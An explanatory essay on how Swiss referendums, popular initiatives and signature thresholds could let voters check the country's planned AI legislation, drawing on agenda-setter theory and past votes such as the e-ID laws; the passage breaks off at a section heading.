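# Swiss referendums and popular initiatives as a public check on AI legislation

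## Swiss popular votes and the AI rules they could apply to

Switzerland is a federal republic of 26 cantons whose citizens elect a parliament and also vote directly on national laws and constitutional changes. Citizens can force a vote on a law that parliament has passed if 50,000 voters demand an optional referendum. They can also propose a constitutional change through a popular initiative, which goes to the ballot if 100,000 voters sign it.

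It is now a practical question whether referendums and popular initiatives could give the public a check on AI rules, in Switzerland or in a country that copied them. The Swiss government is preparing the country's first AI legislation and plans to open the draft to public comment in spring 2027. Geneva will host an international AI summit that June. Swiss voters have not yet voted on an AI act, so any answer has to draw on the constitution and on votes about other technologies, such as the one in March 2021 that rejected a law on electronic identity.

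Swiss citizens can use the optional referendum to try to stop an AI law that parliament has passed, whether they find it too strict or too permissive. If parliament has done nothing, they can use a popular initiative to try to force it to act.

### The legal definitions

Articles 138 to 142 of the Federal Constitution set out who can demand a national vote, what it can cover, and which majority decides it. Besides the popular initiative and the optional referendum, which depend on signatures, they provide for a mandatory referendum, which is held automatically.

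| | Optional referendum | Mandatory referendum | Popular initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 1874 | 1848 | 1891 |
| Subject | Federal acts, some decrees of parliament, some treaties | Above all, constitutional changes proposed by parliament | Constitutional changes proposed by citizens |
| Trigger | 50,000 voters or eight cantons | None needed | 100,000 voters |
| Time to collect | 100 days from official publication | None | 18 months from official publication |
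| Majority | Of all votes | Of all votes and of the cantons | Of all votes and of the cantons |

The optional referendum works as a veto. Most Swiss laws are open to one, according to ch.ch, the public information site of the Swiss authorities, but most come into force without a vote because nobody collects the required signatures. If a challenged law goes to a vote, it takes effect only if a majority of those voting accept it. The constitution sets no minimum turnout. But parliament can declare an act urgent and put it into force at once. The vote then comes afterwards, and a rejected act lapses a year after parliament passed it.

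Constitutional changes need a double majority, meaning a majority of votes nationwide and a majority of cantonal votes. Each canton's vote follows the result among its own voters. Twenty cantons have one vote and six have half a vote, for a total of 23, so a proposal needs at least 12 cantonal votes. A proposal that most voters support can therefore fail if its supporters are concentrated in too few cantons.

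The popular initiative in its present form dates from 1891, when citizens gained the right to propose a change to part of the constitution. They could already demand a complete revision, and still can under Article 138. A committee can submit either a general request or a finished text, and nearly all submit a finished text. Parliament must declare an initiative wholly or partly invalid if it mixes those two forms, joins unrelated subjects or breaches mandatory rules of international law. Otherwise parliament must put the text to a vote unchanged.

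Parliament can answer an initiative with a counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal is a rival constitutional text on the same ballot. Voters may accept both and mark which they prefer if both pass. An indirect counter-proposal is an ordinary law, which parliament offers in the hope that the sponsors will withdraw the initiative or voters will find it unnecessary.

Swiss citizens cannot use a popular initiative to propose ordinary federal laws. Anyone who wanted to ban face recognition in railway stations would have to propose a constitutional amendment, win a double majority, and then depend on parliament to pass an ordinary law implementing the ban, including which authority enforces it and what the penalties are.

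### An imaginary AI act, from draft to vote

Suppose the Federal Council (*Bundesrat*), Switzerland's seven-member government, wants to require employers to tell job applicants when an AI system has ranked them, and to fine employers who don't. It asks a ministry to draft the law and a report explaining each article. The Federal Council then opens a public consultation, which must normally last at least three months. Cantons, parties, business associations and unions send in their views, and any private person can too.

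Consultation can change a bill a good deal before parliament sees it. A recent example outside AI is the bill on sustainable corporate governance, an indirect counter-proposal to an initiative on large companies' responsibility for human rights and the environment. Most respondents supported the idea of a counter-proposal, but the government still eased its draft in response to their comments. According to the Bundesrat's *Neues Gesetz für die nachhaltige Unternehmensführung* (2026), the government focused companies' duties of care on their most serious risks and reduced the penalties. It adopted the revised bill for submission to parliament on 25 November 2026. Employers' associations could likewise use consultation to get the fines in the imaginary AI act cut before any voter had a say.

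The bill next goes to one of parliament's two chambers, the 200-member National Council or the 46-member Council of States, where a committee examines it first. Each chamber can amend the bill, refuse to take it up or send it back to the government. If the chambers pass different versions, the bill goes back and forth between them. If they still disagree after three rounds in each chamber, a joint conference looks for a compromise. Both chambers then hold a final vote on the same text.

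The 100 days begin when the Federal Gazette publishes the act. By the deadline, the committee must have 50,000 signatures certified and delivered to the Federal Chancellery. Voters must fill in their details by hand, and each sheet may carry names from only one commune, because the communes check the signatures against their electoral rolls. ch.ch advises campaigners to prepare the sheets while parliament is still debating and to collect more signatures than they need, because some are usually invalid. Several groups can collect against the same act for opposite reasons, and their signatures count together. For example, a business lobby that thought the duty to inform applicants too heavy and a union that thought the fines too small could together force a vote.

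If the signatures fall short, the act comes into force on a date the Federal Council chooses. If there are enough, the Federal Council sets a voting day and must announce it at least four months ahead. Voters then accept or reject the whole act, so they cannot, for example, keep the duty to inform and strike out the fines. The act comes into force if they accept it; otherwise the existing rules remain.

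Even after a yes vote, much of the detail remains open. The act might require employers to inform applicants "in a suitable form" and leave the Federal Council to define that form in an ordinance, a set of binding rules that the government makes under a law. Citizens cannot force a federal vote on an ordinance by collecting signatures.

### Swiss AI rules in December 2026

The actual legislation is still being drafted. It began with *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), an overview of the options by the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM in German, OFCOM in English). Lawyers at the Federal Office of Justice compared Swiss law with the EU's AI Act and with the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In their legal analysis, which BAKOM published with the overview, they found that existing Swiss law already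 applies in full to AI. Joining the convention would still require amendments, and moving towards the EU's act would require much more extensive legislation.

The government chose the lighter model. The Federal Council announced in *AI regulation*, a press release of 12 February 2025, that Switzerland would ratify the convention, amend Swiss law as needed, and continue to regulate AI in particular sectors such as healthcare and transport. Rules that apply to all sectors will cover only matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025 but has not yet ratified it.

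The convention alone will do little inside Switzerland. According to *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Bär & Karrer, it does not bind private parties directly and gives them no claims they could bring in court. Companies will have to disclose their use of AI or assess its risks only if parliament writes those duties into Swiss law, so a public check on the implementing legislation matters more than one on the treaty.

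That legislation is late. When the Federal Council took its decision, lawyers expected a draft by the end of 2026, according to the law firm CMS's commentary *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*. No draft has appeared as of early December. The consultation will now take place in spring 2027, according to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 28 October. OFCOM says the draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Until there is a text, nobody can tell how heavy the duties will be or which groups would have reason to oppose them.

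Voluntary measures have moved faster. In October OFCOM published a guide that helps associations and companies write their own AI codes of conduct, with ready-made passages at three levels of detail. It also published a survey of what federal agencies are doing about AI in their own fields. Industry standards and voluntary commitments are to follow. The Federal Council's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), a press release from February, explains that the government started with voluntary measures because they can begin soon, while legislation usually takes several years. This part of Swiss AI policy will therefore develop without an act that anyone could challenge in a referendum, a consequence the government does not discuss.

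Parliament has also had to deal with AI in copyright law. In 2025 the Federal Council proposed a copyright bill that would make large online services such as Google pay media companies for using their journalism. By June 2026 both chambers had sent it back, the Council of States with no votes against. The bill was designed for search engines, and members wanted to know who should pay when a company trains an AI model on news articles or an AI application reworks them. Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025), which the trade magazine updated after the vote, reports that justice minister Beat Jans supported the return. Work has also begun on parliament's separate instruction to protect journalism and other copyrighted works against use by AI providers. Combining the two projects will probably delay the payments by about two years.

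The government and many members of parliament differ on international AI rules. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, welcomed international governance of AI in July 2026 on condition that it stay "minimal". By October, National Council members from every parliamentary group were asking for the global risks of AI to be central to the Geneva summit, according to Schurter (2026) in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. That same month, thirty members of the two chambers founded a parliamentary group on AI, which Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) links to both the summit and the coming consultation.

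The most specific demand came from Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the National Council, and 14 co-signatories. Their motion would instruct the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from especially capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported in November that the Federal Council shares part of the concern but opposes the motion. The motion would still bind the government if both chambers passed it.

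### What voters could challenge

An act to carry out the AI convention would be open to an optional referendum, like any other federal act. Parliament's approval of the convention would be too, because the treaty requires new federal legislation. The constitution allows parliament to attach the legal amendments to that approval. Voters would then decide on both in a single question, so a campaign against the rules on risk assessment, for example, would also put ratification at risk.

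The preference for sector-by-sector rules could have the opposite effect. If parliament amends health law in one year and transport law in another, opponents of the whole approach will need 50,000 signatures each time, and a group that cares about hospitals may have no interest in self-driving cars. Where a ministry can change a sector's rules by ordinance, opponents will not be able to call a referendum.

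The copyright bill will be open to a referendum if parliament passes it, but its return to the government has delayed this. Codes of conduct and industry standards are not open to a referendum because they are not acts of parliament. Rösti's position on international rules and de Ventura's motion are not open to one either. A vote could follow only if the summit led to a treaty that Switzerland wanted to join and that fell within the categories open to a vote.

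In December 2026, therefore, opponents of the government's AI policy have no AI act to challenge in a referendum, but they could start a popular initiative at any time. An initiative may be more useful to those who want stricter rules than the government is planning, because rejecting a modest law in a referendum does not produce a stronger one.

The argument that the Swiss devices would give citizens a check on AI rules rests on seven premises:

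- A veto moves the rules in the direction that voters want.
- Ordinary citizens, and not only well-funded organisations, can collect the signatures.
- A successful initiative becomes working law.
- The vote comes early enough to matter.
- The rules that matter most are among those open to a vote.
- Voters can judge a technical proposal well enough to decide on it.
- The devices also work outside Switzerland.

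## What a no vote leaves in force

In an optional referendum on an act on AI, voters can only accept the act parliament has passed or keep the existing rules, even if they would prefer something else. A veto therefore protects them from an act that most of them like less than the existing rules. Whether it also moves the rules towards what they want depends on how good the existing rules are and on what parliament does after the defeat.

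### The agenda-setter model

The standard theory of this problem comes from American school budgets. In many towns a school board proposes a budget and the residents vote on it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) calls whoever writes the proposal the agenda setter. Only the board can propose a budget, so residents who want a medium-sized one cannot keep voting no until somebody offers it. If they vote no, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

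Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the board wants as much money as it can get, so it asks for the largest budget that at least half the voters prefer to the fallback. That amount depends on the middle voter, whose preferred budget is larger than half the other voters want and smaller than the other half want. If the fallback already gives the middle voter enough, the board cannot raise spending. If it gives too little, a smaller fallback lets the board win a larger budget. With a fallback of zero, a no vote might close the schools, and to avoid that, residents will approve far more than they want. Most residents may therefore be better off if the board can spend a certain amount without asking them, because they then have a tolerable budget to fall back on.

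Simon Hug and George Tsebelis applied this reasoning to national politics in *Veto Players and Referendums around the World* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree to a change before it can take effect. A referendum makes the voters another veto player, with roughly the preferences of the middle voter. Adding a player can only shrink the set of changes that everyone accepts, so referendums tend to preserve existing rules. Any further gain for voters depends on who can call the vote and who writes the question. In Switzerland, citizens can call a vote on a law, but parliament writes the question.

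### A worked example

AI rules can be placed on a scale of strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest anyone proposes). In this example, the existing Swiss rules are at 2, since general laws such as the data protection law already apply to AI, and the middle voter wants 5. Everyone votes for whichever option is closer to their own ideal.

With the existing rules at 2 and the middle voter at 5, a bill at 7 passes. The halfway point between 2 and 7 is 4.5, and everyone whose ideal lies above it votes yes, including the middle voter and everyone who wants stricter rules. A bill at 9 fails because the halfway point rises to 5.5, so the middle voter votes no, as does everyone who wants looser rules. In general, if the existing rules are at *q* and the middle voter is at *m*, a bill passes if it lies between *q* and 2*m* − *q*, which in this example is between 2 and 8.

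| Existing rules | Bill | Distance of the existing rules from 5 | Distance of the bill from 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 4 | Fails, 2 stays |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Passes |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Fails, 7 stays |
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 4 | Passes |

If voters reject the bill at 9, the rules stay at 2, although a majority would have liked something stricter. A parliament that wants 9 and can predict the vote will instead offer a bill just under 8, which passes. Because voters can veto the bill, the new rules are just under 8 instead of 9, which is clearly better for the middle voter. But they are still nearly as far from that voter's preferred 5 as the old rules were.

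The same arithmetic applies to a law that loosens rules. If the existing rules are at 7, voters accept a bill at 4 and reject one at 2. A no vote keeps the strict rules in place, so the veto is as useful to people who want AI regulation as to people who don't.

Technology can change what an old law achieves even when its text stays the same. Article 21 of the Swiss Data Protection Act requires companies to tell people about important decisions that rest exclusively on automated processing, such as when software rejects a job applicant on its own. If employers switch to AI systems that rank applicants for a recruiter, who approves the list with a click, they can argue that the duty no longer applies because a person took part in the decision.

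If enough rules lose their effect in this way, the status quo moves from 2 to 0. The bill at 9 that voters would have rejected earlier now passes, because it is 4 points from what the middle voter wants and the existing rules are 5 points away, even though voters want no stricter rules than before. An industry association that defeats a bill today may therefore face a stricter one later and lose. This only follows if voters notice that the existing rules have weakened, which they may not, since a law that nobody enforces can still look sound on paper.

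An existing rule can also become too strict as AI improves. Requiring a doctor to check every scan does patients little harm while the software is poor. Once the software is better than the doctor, the same rule causes delays for no benefit, and voters may accept a much looser one rather than keep it.

### Where Swiss politics departs from the model

Romer and Rosenthal deliberately limited their model to a single vote, with full turnout and a setter who knows what the voters want. In a second paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), they considered uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. Rosenthal later conceded in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

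Two of the simplifications matter for an AI act. First, such an act has many parts, so voters may want stricter supervision and lighter paperwork at once, which a single number can't describe. Second, parliament can propose something else after a vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which one setter makes a series of proposals, each adapted to whatever the earlier votes have left in place. The setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the rules were at the start, even if the voters think ahead. This requires enough possible policies that the setter can keep finding a change that some majority will accept.

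That is not a forecast for Switzerland, where proposals are years apart, with elections in between, and the 246 members of parliament do not all favour the same outcome. Still, parliament could revise an AI act piece by piece, relying on a different majority each time. Members of a legislature also vote on every proposal, while Swiss citizens vote on an ordinary law only if somebody collects the required signatures.

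Bern and Nidwalden have weakened the setter's monopoly. In both cantons, a certain number of citizens can force a vote on a law and put their own alternative beside it, according to Ezzaini, Wüthrich and colleagues (2024), in *The World of Referendums*. Opponents can then challenge one disputed provision without defeating the rest of the law. On the scale above, citizens could answer parliament's bill at 7 with one at 5, and theirs would win. Federal laws have no such procedure, and in September 2000 Swiss voters rejected an initiative to create one.

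### How often voters reject a challenged law

By March 2024 the Swiss had voted on 210 challenged laws and rejected 87, or 41% (Federal Statistical Office, 2024). They had voted on ten more by the end of 2026, and the share rejected is still just over 40%.

In 2024, voters rejected four of the six laws from parliament that were put to a vote: a pension reform, a motorway programme and two changes to tenancy law. But they approved the separate taxation of married people in March 2026. On 29 November that year, projections showed 54% support for a law that makes it easier to export arms to 36 partner countries, according to Швейцария Деловая's *Так проголосовала Швейцария 29 ноября 2026 года* (2026).

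The arms law loosens existing rules, as did several laws that voters have refused. The two tenancy changes would have made it easier for landlords to end a lease. A revision of the Hunting Act in September 2020 would have made it easier to shoot wolves. It failed with 48.1% of the vote, according to the ballot tables of the Federal Statistical Office. Fifteen of the 26 cantons were in favour, but only the national total counts. So the veto has protected existing regulation as well as blocking new regulation, which fits the lower half of the table above.

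Voters reject challenged laws less often than they used to. According to Swissvotes, a database of all federal votes, three of the four laws that faced the first optional referendums in 1875 and 1876 failed, including one on the right to vote that got 49.43%. Ezzaini and colleagues calculated that voters have accepted 70.1% of challenged laws since 1970. For a law passed today, a failure rate of three in ten is a better starting point than the average of two in five since the 19th century.

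Neither figure is the chance that a new law will fail, because opponents challenge few laws. Swiss political scientists usually put the share at about 7% of acts open to a referendum. If voters reject two in five of the challenged acts, they stop roughly 3% of all eligible acts.

The challenged laws are also not a random sample. An organisation that must collect 50,000 signatures and pay for a campaign will pick a law it thinks it can beat, or one that angers its members enough to make a losing campaign worthwhile. Laws that interest few people go unchallenged, even if most voters would reject them. Parliament also shapes the sample when it softens a bill to avoid a challenge. Results from the cantons suggest how much such factors matter. Cantonal voters have accepted 54.2% of challenged laws since 1970, but the rate ranges from 26.7% in Jura to 85.7% in Aargau. Voters in Jura have rejected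 challenged laws about five times as often as voters in Aargau. The cantons differ in how many signatures they require, which matters they open to a vote and how their parties behave, so this ratio does not measure how much more hostile Jura's voters are to legislation.

The record suggests that probably nobody will challenge the coming AI legislation. If somebody does, the legislation is more likely to pass than fail, but defeat would not be unusual.

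### The electronic identity votes of 2021 and 2025

An electronic identity, or e-ID, lets people prove who they are online, for instance to order a criminal record extract or buy alcohol. The Swiss have voted on e-ID laws twice. The first vote is the best example in technology legislation of a veto that led to a new law closer to what opponents of the rejected one had asked for.

Under the first law, private companies would have issued the e-ID. The state would have confirmed each applicant's identity and supervised the companies. The government argued that business could develop the technology faster and keep it up to date. A joint venture of banks, insurers and state-owned companies was ready to become the main issuer.

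Organisations active in digital politics launched the referendum, with support from the left and the Pirate Party. Many of these opponents wanted an e-ID but objected to a company issuing what amounted to a digital passport, or holding the data about where people used it. On 7 March 2021, 64.4% of voters rejected the law. Concerns about private management and data protection were decisive, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to hold referendum on introducing electronic ID*.

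After that vote, private companies could still offer identity services such as online logins, without the supervision that the law would have introduced. Voters had blocked an official e-ID from private issuers, which left Switzerland with no official e-ID.

Within days of the no vote, members of all six parliamentary groups filed identical motions for a state-run e-ID, and both chambers had approved them by June 2022. The government presented its bill in November 2023, and parliament passed the new law on 20 December 2024.

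| | Law rejected in 2021 | Law accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Private companies under state supervision | The federal government |
| Main place where the data sit | With the issuer | On the holder's phone |
| Main opponents | Digital organisations, the left, the Pirate Party | Small conservative parties, groups from the protests against pandemic measures, the Pirate Party |
| Share voting yes | 35.6% | 50.4% |

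The redraft met the main demand of 2021, but three groups still collected signatures against the new law. The main committee's supporters included the conservative Federal Democratic Union, the youth wing of the right-wing Swiss People's Party and Friends of the Constitution. The Pirate Party and Mass-Voll, a movement that had grown out of protests against pandemic measures, each ran its own campaign. The groups were at odds, and when they delivered the signatures in Bern, the president of Mass-Voll slapped a Federal Democratic Union politician. Together they collected 55,344 valid signatures, about 5,300 more than they needed.

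The main committee maintained that the new law repeated the mistakes of the old one. Supporters pointed out that the e-ID would be free, voluntary and run by the state. The government would settle the details by ordinance. To address doubts about them, the Bundesrat (2025) decided in June to publish the draft ordinance before the vote. Under one provision, the e-ID app would warn users about authorities or companies that ask for data improperly.

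On 28 September 2025 the law passed with 50.4%, a margin of about 21,000 votes according to ICTjournal's *L'e-ID arrivera plus tard que prévu à cause de l'IA* (2026). Support had risen by almost 15 points since 2021. It is hard to tell how much of that came from the redraft, because four and a half years had passed and largely different groups campaigned against the second law.

The large no vote had some effect even though it lost. Afterwards the Federal Office of Justice announced that the e-ID would be "unlinkable" from its first day. Each person receives a batch of technically different e-IDs and presents each only once, so a shop and an insurer, for example, cannot use the e-ID to tell that they have dealt with the same person. When the batch runs out, the app fetches a new one.

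Opponents also complained about the conduct of the vote. Several complaints reached the Federal Supreme Court, and the government put off formally confirming the result and bringing the law into force until the court had decided.

Technical problems have since delayed the launch more than legal challenges did. The yes campaign had told voters on its website, ja-zur-eid.ch, that the e-ID would probably be available from 2026, and the first target was that summer. Then the federal audit office found that important work on issuing the e-ID and on the underlying infrastructure was unfinished, and raised concerns about encryption. The government moved the launch to 1 December 2026, as Biometric Update's *Why Switzerland postponed the rollout of its digital ID* reported.

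In June 2026 it dropped that date too, this time because of AI. People are supposed to be able to get their e-ID online. The app checks their details against official records and, if they match, delivers the e-ID to their phone within minutes, according to fedpol, the federal police office. Somebody who can convincingly fake another person's face could obtain that person's e-ID. The Federal Office of Justice wants better deepfake detection and better protection against malicious software before the e-ID is introduced. *New Timeline for the Introduction of the e-ID and the Trust Infrastructure* (eid.admin.ch, 2026) gives security priority over the original date.

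By October there was still no new launch date. Inside IT's *Bund sucht Leitung E-ID* (2026) describes a proposal for an "E-ID to Go", a reduced version that would only prove the holder's age. Some politicians want to begin with passport offices, where staff can see the applicant. Digitale Gesellschaft, one of the groups behind the 2021 referendum, is now among those pressing for a launch, in *Jetzt E-ID sicher einführen statt weiter warten* ("Introduce the e-ID safely now instead of waiting any longer", 2026).

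The first no vote led to a new law that some leading opponents of the rejected one prefer, and it has also left Switzerland without an official e-ID for almost six years. The veto does not account for all of that time, since a private e-ID might have run into the same trouble with deepfakes. But a later launch means the e-ID has to withstand more convincing fakes.

### Why a redraft is not guaranteed

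The constitution does not oblige parliament to try again after a no vote. In the e-ID case it had good reason to, because almost everyone in parliament wanted some kind of e-ID and preferred a state-run one to none. The opponents had also made one clear demand, which parliament could meet without giving up the project. Other no votes have led to different results.

The opposite happened with climate policy. In June 2021, three months after the first e-ID vote, 51.6% of voters rejected a CO2 act that would have introduced a levy on airline tickets and allowed higher charges on fossil fuels. Parliament's next version left out the new taxes, so people who had voted no because the act was too weak got a weaker one. Ballots don't show why people voted no, and politicians will tend to listen to the opponents who seem most able to defeat them again.

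After voters rejected the revised Hunting Act in 2020, parliament passed a narrower revision in December 2022 that still contained much of what the opponents had fought. It allowed cantons to shoot wolves before they had done any damage. Opponents would have had to pay for a second campaign to defeat it, and nobody collected enough signatures to force a vote.

Sometimes lawmakers never produce a redraft that voters accept. Swiss law fixes the minimum rate at which pension funds convert a retiree's compulsory savings into a yearly pension. In 2010, 2017 and 2024, voters rejected reforms that would have lowered this rate, and it is still 6.8%. People now live longer, so the same rate costs the funds more. Each no vote kept the same text in force, but with a somewhat different effect. An old data protection rule might similarly cover less and less of what AI systems do.

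With AI, the most likely difficulty is that parliament doesn't much want strict rules. On the same scale, the existing rules are at 2 and the middle voter is at 5. If most members of parliament want 3, they will pass a bill at 3, which the middle voter would accept as a small improvement. Campaigners who want 5 would have to persuade people to refuse that improvement in the hope of getting a better one. But parliament would rather keep the existing rules than pass the law the campaigners want, because 2 is closer to 3 than 5 is.

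The planned ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention would give parliament a reason to try again after a defeat, but only with a bill strict enough to meet the convention. Campaigners for tougher rules would also run a risk if a business association that wants no new duties joined them in calling for a no vote, because the association would get its way if parliament then did nothing.

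## Signature thresholds and who can force a vote

Opponents of an AI act would need 50,000 valid signatures to force a vote on it. Switzerland had 5,567,120 eligible voters in 2023, according to the Federal Statistical Office, so a referendum requires signatures from 0.9% of the electorate and an initiative 1.8%. Any citizen may start either kind of signature drive without the backing of a party or association, but most people who succeed have an organisation behind them, though it needn't be large.

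### What 50,000 signatures take

The deadline makes a referendum harder to force than the percentage of voters required would suggest. A referendum committee has 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, or 500 a day. An initiative committee needs 100,000 but has 18 months, which works out to about 180 a day.

If a volunteer outside a supermarket collects ten signatures an hour, 50,000 signatures take 5,000 hours. Fifty volunteers could collect them by each working an hour a day for the full 100 days. Other people would have to sort the sheets by commune, send them for certification and follow up on any that aren't returned. The committee also needs extra signatures in case some are invalid. Opponents of the arms export law on the ballot in November 2026 submitted 58,952, almost 9,000 more than required, according to the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei) notice that the drive had succeeded,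 *Referendum gegen die Änderung vom 19. Dezember 2025* (2026).

The signature thresholds used to be much higher relative to the electorate. The referendum of 1874 required 30,000 signatures and the initiative of 1891 required 50,000. In 1891, 50,000 signatures were 7.6% of all voters (Leemann 2015, *Political Conflict and Direct Democracy*), so 30,000 were about 4.6%. Both numbers stayed the same for decades while the electorate grew. Women gained the federal vote in 1971, which more than doubled the electorate, and in September 1977 voters approved today's thresholds. For the initiative, this only restored roughly the percentage that had applied just before women could vote, and the electorate has grown since. At 4.6%, opponents of a law would now need about 254,000 signatures, or more than 2,500 a day.

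A country that copied the Swiss referendum would probably copy the percentage rather than the number. With rounded electorates, the Swiss percentages come to this:

| | Eligible voters | Referendum (0.9%) | Per day over 100 days | Initiative (1.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 5.57 million | 50,000 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Poland | 29 million | 260,000 | 2,600 | 520,000 |
| United States | 245 million | 2.2 million | 22,000 | 4.4 million |
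| European Union | 360 million | 3.2 million | 32,000 | 6.5 million |

The EU has its own petition, the European Citizens' Initiative. It needs a million signatures within a year, with minimum numbers from at least seven member states, and people can sign online. That is just under 0.3% of the EU's voters, and organisers must collect about 2,700 signatures a day. Most registered initiatives have still fallen short of these requirements. The European Commission must reply to a successful initiative but doesn't have to propose a law. A binding EU referendum on Swiss terms would need more than three times as many signatures in less than a third of the time, so organisers would have to collect them about twelve times as fast.

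A bigger population also has more people to collect signatures, as Leemann points out, so researchers usually measure the signature requirement as a percentage. But a committee in Zurich can reach most Swiss voters in German, while an EU committee would need volunteers and leaflets in two dozen languages. The same percentage is therefore harder to reach in the EU, and it favours organisations that already have branches in many countries.

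### Whether lower thresholds lead to more votes

It seems obvious that a lower threshold would produce more votes, but studies disagree about how large the effect is, and some find none.

The best evidence that thresholds matter comes from German towns. German states set the number of signatures for a local initiative as a percentage of voters, and the percentage drops once a town passes a certain size. A town with 49,900 inhabitants might need 7%, for example, while one with 50,100 needs 6%. The towns are otherwise alike, so if the second has more initiatives, the lower threshold is the likely reason. Arnold and Freier (2015) used many such pairs in *Signature requirements and citizen initiatives* and found that lowering the requirement by one percentage point raises the chance of an initiative petition in a given town and year by 8 to 10 percentage points.

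That effect is large, but it concerns petitions, not all of which lead to a vote, and thresholds several times higher than the Swiss federal ones. Switzerland could not cut its referendum threshold by a full percentage point, because the threshold is only 0.9%. The comparison also assumes that no other relevant rule changes at the same town size, but German states also tie other rules to town size, such as the number of council seats.

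Leemann studied all 274 federal initiatives that Swiss committees submitted between 1920 and 2011. Committees submitted more initiatives as the required share of voters fell and as voters switched parties more. They submitted eight in 2011, when the statistical model predicts 7.7. With the 1920 threshold, equivalent to about 267,000 signatures in 2011, the model predicts 2.1. But much else changed in Switzerland over those 90 years. When Leemann compared cantons instead, the effect was only about half as large, with roughly one fewer initiative for each extra percentage point, against 1.75 fewer in the national figures. Leemann also expects that parties would respond to a higher threshold by spending more on collecting signatures.

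Other studies of the cantons find little evidence that signature thresholds affect the number of votes. Barankay, Sciarini and Trechsel (2003), in *Institutional Openness and the use of Referendums and Popular Initiatives*, studied cantonal votes from 1970 to 1996 and found no robust link between the number of votes and either the signatures required or the time allowed to collect them. Barankay (2020), in *Political Activism When Voters Have a Limited Attention Span*, repeated the analysis with data on 21 cantons, comparing each canton before and after its requirement changed. Valais, for example, halved the requirement for constitutional initiatives in 1994, from about 7% of voters to 3.5%. Comparing each canton over time rules out differences in political culture between cantons as an explanation. In one version of the analysis, higher thresholds were associated with fewer referendums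 on laws. In a version that accounted for busy and quiet periods, none of the threshold effects was statistically significant.

Barankay suggests that campaigns compete for signatures, and that more of them compete when signing is easy. If a shopper will stop at only one stall, two environmental groups collecting on the same square each get fewer signatures. The data can't confirm this directly because they cover only proposals that reached the ballot.

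Across countries, the time allowed for collecting signatures may matter more than the number required. In *Designing (Out) Democracy*, Graves and Magni Berton examined 22 procedures in 15 countries between 1980 and 2023, including attempts that never reached a vote. In their preliminary results, signature thresholds explain little about how many attempts are made. Attempts are more common where collection periods are longer and less common where a vote counts only if enough people take part. This fits the arithmetic above, since a country that copied the Swiss 0.9% and allowed only 50 days would have a much weaker referendum.

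I would put most weight on the German study for the direction of the effect, and very little on it for the size.

### Who collects them

Even with a low threshold, most initiatives come from people with political connections. Leemann traced who launched the 176 initiatives that reached a vote between 1920 and 2011. Groups without national politicians launched slightly more over time, but parties and national politicians account for most of the increase. In recent decades, parties and national politicians have launched almost twice as many as the other groups. The difference depends partly on how a political initiative is defined. For example, an initiative on postal services counts as political although a union launched it, because more than two thirds of its committee were current or former members of parliament.

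An initiative can succeed without a party or large organisation behind it at the start. Relatives of a girl who had been the victim of a sex crime launched one for the lifelong detention of dangerous offenders, and voters accepted it in 2004. Their cause needed little explanation on the street, but an initiative on who is liable when an AI agent makes a contract would need much more.

Parties have reasons to collect signatures even for an initiative they expect to lose. A signature drive brings them publicity, gives their members something to do, and can force rivals to take a position that splits their own voters. Leemann found that committees submit more initiatives in election years. The next federal election is in October 2027, a few months after the planned consultation on the AI legislation, so a party could well find an AI initiative useful by then.

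### Concessions before any vote

The Swiss political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that an organisation can get what it wants without collecting signatures if parliament believes it could collect enough to force a vote. A defeat at the ballot wastes years of work, so the government and parliament negotiate with the organisations that can force a vote, and change the bill until those organisations can accept it. In Neidhart's account, the referendum had turned Swiss lawmaking into a system of negotiation. Some of this negotiation happens during consultation.

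Suppose the majority in parliament values its AI act at 100 points. Swiss voters have rejected about three in ten challenged laws since 1970. If an employers' association is sure to get the signatures and has an average chance of winning the vote, its threat lowers the act's expected value by 30 points. The majority should therefore accept any amendment that averts the challenge and lowers the act's value by less than 30 points. If the opponents are a small group with only a one-in-four chance of collecting the 50,000 signatures, the expected loss is 7.5 points, and parliament can ignore most of what the group wants. The signature threshold thus affects whose objections parliament takes into account before anyone starts collecting signatures.

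The threat of a referendum also has to be believable. If an association would have to spend more on the campaign than the amendment is worth to its members, it is probably bluffing, and parliament may guess that.

This effect is hard to measure because a successful threat prevents the vote. That may also explain why researchers find little effect of thresholds when they count votes. If a lower threshold makes the threat stronger, parliament gives way more often, and the number of referendums can stay the same while the laws change. Leemann makes this point about referendums and does not expect the number held to depend on how hard it is to force one. But the number would also stay the same if thresholds made no difference, so counting votes cannot show which explanation is right.

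A better test compares laws with what voters want, as Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016) did for the Swiss cantons. They found that referendums and initiatives bring policy closer to voters' preferences mainly where politicians and voters disagree. This is encouraging for a public check on AI rules, though the study covers cantonal policy in general and doesn't isolate the effect of threatening a vote.

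Voters take no part in the negotiation itself, but they influence it because an organisation's bargaining power depends on how they would vote. A demand that most people would find outrageous gives an organisation little leverage. But few people will have a view on a detailed provision about risk assessments, so an organisation with money for a campaign has more room to press its demands on such details.

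### Who could challenge an AI act

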